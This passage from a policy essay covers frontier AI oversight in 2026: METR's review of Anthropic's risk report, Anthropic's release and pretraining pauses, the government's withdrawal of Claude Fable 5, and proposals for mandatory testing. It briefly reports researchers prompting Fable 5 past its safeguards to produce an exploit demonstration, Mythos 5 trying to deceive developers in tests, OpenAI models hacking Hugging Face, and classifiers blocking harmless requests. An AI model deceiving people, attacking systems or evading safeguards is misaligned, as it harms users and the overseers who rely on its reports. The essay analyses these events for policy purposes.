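METR's November assessment of AI-accelerated research shows the value and limits of deeper access. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but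 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

That is still an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes making such access routine, with levels of assurance that range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The higher levels address the problem in the French breast implant case, where the auditor saw what the factory chose to show, but they would also be expensive and intrusive.

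Embedded evaluators may come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, as some FAA managers did with Boeing. Unlike Boeing's certification engineers, they don't draw a salary from the company they check, but Anthropic granted their access voluntarily, and no law requires the company to maintain it.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

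The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. According to a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it.

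Anthropic measured a safeguard, found it inadequate and delayed the release, which is close to what the 2023 policy promised. Unlike the government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, this pause did not require outside pressure. It came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that something other than the promise could make the company stop. The pause also complicates Karnofsky's argument about competition. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted the delay, though it might not accept one of a year.

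The financial cost of the delay is hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had completed a record $81 billion share offering less than two weeks earlier, and that its shares rose on news of the delay. A day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. A company under more financial pressure might have judged the same classifiers good enough.

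Outsiders also can't tell what would end the pause. Anthropic did not announce a failure rate that the classifiers must reach, so if it resumes releases in February, outsiders won't know whether it did so because the classifiers improved or because a rival launched something better. They could tell if Anthropic published a criterion and METR's embedded staff confirmed that the classifiers met it.

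Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary restraint either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Johnson adds that Amodei prefers this to limiting computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and that a federal AI centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Under such a law, Anthropic would have to convince outside testers that its classifiers were ready.

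## The US government's withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The United States has no federal law requiring frontier models to pass outside tests before release. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used export controls to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market three days after launch. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that gave officials no power to license AI models. The government let the models return once Anthropic had supplied new evidence about its safeguards.

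### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

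The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before release to those partners, not before public release, and warns that the threshold for coverage might never become public.

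The order states that this part of it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers therefore keep control over when they release a model, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part in such a scheme, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

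Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models for testing before and after release. These agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department, but the new order gave the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department.

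### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next.

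Researchers at Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of the researchers' report, the government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

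On 26 June the government let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards. Its users were known organisations that defend networks, while Fable 5 was open to the public, so safeguards mattered much more for Fable 5.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

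Officials worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a more specific fear, attributed to anonymous sources, that a China-linked group might use the bypass to access Mythos 5's abilities.

The general worry about bypasses was reasonable. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If only safeguards separated Fable 5 from those abilities, a bypass could have been very serious. Officials could not have known within three days of launch how far this bypass went, and withdrawing the model later would not undo the theft of a secret or repair a wrecked power grid.

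Anthropic then tested whether other models had the abilities that the bypass exposed. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, attackers could already get elsewhere whatever the reported technique gave them, and withholding Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them this ability.

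Anthropic had a large financial interest in this finding, though outsiders could check it by giving the same tasks to the other models. The finding shows that the Amazon researchers had not reached Fable 5's most dangerous abilities, but a better technique might still reach them.

Independent experts mostly sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The suspension also hurt security, because the defenders using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

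I would judge the officials more harshly if they had kept the controls for months. A short pause to investigate is easier to defend than the lack of any stated test for ending it.

### The evidence for Fable 5's return

Anthropic and the government worked together on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

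CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Its verdict should be the most valuable evidence, since CAISI did not build either set. However, Anthropic reports only that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", without giving a failure rate or describing what they tried. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which the government had just treated as inadequate. It is hard to see why the model had to be withdrawn if the old safeguards were already that strong, and if they weren't, the same praise is weak evidence for the new ones.

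The company also made promises. In a letter that Sobhan describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. Like the signed form for federal software, these commitments concern how the company behaves rather than how well its product works. The early access could still produce better evidence about the next model if the testers have enough time and publish their findings.

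### Why one blocked technique proves little about others

The 99% figure measures whether the new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop that technique, much as a Chinese company may tune a chatbot on the questions it will later face in its assessment. A high score was therefore likely, and failing to get one would have been alarming.

As an invented example, suppose that attackers know 20 techniques that each get past the safeguards 30% of the time. The company trains a classifier on one of them and cuts that technique's success rate to 1%. If the training does not help against the other 19, an attacker who uses one of those still succeeds 30% of the time, and the average across all 20 falls only to about 28.6%. The training might help against similar techniques, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how much.

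A better test would withhold some techniques from the company. Testers could collect 50, give the company 40 for training, and measure the classifier against the other 10. Even this test would only cover techniques that resemble known ones. CAISI may have run a similar test, which is one reason the missing details matter.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that scores breadth separately. It rates each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily attackers can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring, but the model had been public for only three days before the suspension.

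The scale also rates a jailbreak at zero if it gives attackers no new ability. Anthropic's example is the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. The Amazon technique would presumably also score zero by Anthropic's account. This is a sensible way to rate harm, though Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which such a scale would have helped it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

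### The cost in harmless requests

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, with a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more attacks because only requests that look clearly safe get through.

Because most requests are harmless, wrongly blocking even a small share of them affects many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each attack it stops. Anthropic did not publish the real rates for its new classifier.

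Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. Still, a developer under pressure to satisfy officials quickly has a strong reason to block more harmless requests. China's filing standard limits how often a chatbot may refuse questions it should answer, but neither Lutnick's reported conditions nor Anthropic's commitments included such a limit.

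### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI faced a different procedure two weeks later. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". About 20 customers had approval when the limited release began on 26 June, and the wider launch followed on 9 July.

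OpenAI complied but said this should not become "the long-term default". It also said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Approving customers checks the users more than the model. It can prevent misuse while testing continues, and it is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that people already depend on. But watching 20 vetted organisations use a model reveals little about how well its safeguards will work with millions of unvetted users. Whoever picks the 20 can also give them a commercial advantage over everyone else.

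OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, although it had just seen the government shut down a rival's product. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, argues that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports her argument in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House summons AI giants behind closed doors: is the US framework for regulating AI models settled?"), along with a letter in which five Democratic senators asked how officials evaluate models and on what basis they had restricted Anthropic's.

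The arrangement has also affected testing abroad. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official defended this as standard policy for American companies' models. Excluding the institute before launch removes a useful second opinion, because it has published some of the most revealing tests of frontier models, including tests in which Mythos 5 tried to deceive real software developers.

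### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and then declined to publish it. The executive order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

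Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either term. Developers can submit a model for a review of up to 30 days and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where the company's employees have limited access.

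Submitting a model so late lets officials test something close to what the public will get, which avoids Boeing's mistake of analysing one version and certifying another. But testing at that stage misses harm that occurs during development. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in an incident involving an unreleased model.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the argument for checking it beforehand is stronger than for a closed model. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American review would probably not reach Chinese developers. American companies that release open models worry that being left out will lead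 customers to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) pointed out that this reason does not apply to the procedure. A company can know who reviews its model, how long the reviewers have and how to appeal without seeing the test questions. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". From the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

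Secrecy may also help the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. At Vogtle, by contrast, anyone could read the acceptance criteria years before the operator had to meet them.

### State laws without an approval step

California, New York and Illinois take almost the opposite approach. Their rules are public, but a developer does not need anyone's approval before releasing a model. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but it has to ask the government to learn whether a model passes a secret capability threshold.

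California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

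None of these laws would have delayed Fable 5. They make a company explain how it decides whether a model is safe enough, and can penalise it for breaking the rules, but the company still makes the decision. Their advantage over the federal intervention is that every large developer knows its duties beforehand and the public can see part of the evidence.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

In the same week as the executive order, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. About a week later, Anthropic published its own plan, modelled on the FAA, which would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The government withdrew Fable 5 two days later. Anthropic's complaint about the withdrawal was consistent with its plan, since it had asked for a durable, transparent process that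 applies equally to every developer.

Members of Congress have several versions of their own. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. Six representatives from both parties introduced it in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

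| Proposal | Check on the model | Can the government stop it? | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation before release | No | Overridden on frontier safety |
| Anthropic's framework | Mandatory testing | Yes, if the model fails | Kept unless federal law is as strong |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and private verifiers | Only by emergency order | Overridden on frontier safety |
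| Senate draft | Duty of care for developers | Yes, if the model is unsafe | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before release. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to retain a private verifier to assess whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would hire their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories hired their auditors, but the government would license the verifiers and Congress's auditors would report each year on their independence.

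The Secretary could then suspend a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, whereas a rule requiring evidence of safety controls before a system may operate puts that burden on the developer.

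Under the act, a provisional order could have covered the whole Fable 5 episode, because the controls lasted only 18 days. But officials would first have needed grounds for thinking that the model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the risk involved help with a cyber weapon, that help would also have had to be unavailable to the public elsewhere, and Anthropic's finding about weaker models would have been directly relevant to that condition. The act would make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still try to justify export controls on other grounds.

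### Objections to mandatory approval

Many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it evaluates. These companies have the models and the expertise, but they would be helping to design their own evaluations.

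CAISI's capacity matters just as much. Under the blueprint, a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, a weakness that the 1938 drug law shared. If Congress gave CAISI the power to block releases but not enough staff, safe models would be delayed. Khan suggests that the government might do the assessments itself rather than wait for a private auditing industry to develop, since there are only about five frontier companies.

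Smaller companies could suffer most from a mandatory check. Khan calls the audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup would meet just as it reached the frontier. The burden would depend on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. The FRONTIER Act reduces it by using verifiers only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but a smaller company could also build a dangerous model.

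高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves because they expect open models to increase competition and strengthen cyber defence. Google prefers an independent, industry-backed body that would verify voluntary audits under federal supervision. OpenAI has moved closer to supporting a binding condition on deployment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked Congress in September for mandatory evaluations before deployment.

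People who want federal rules disagree most sharply about the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, an earlier House draft, the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Khan worries that developers might have to satisfy neither state laws nor federal tests for a time, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while CAISI's tests will take years to build.
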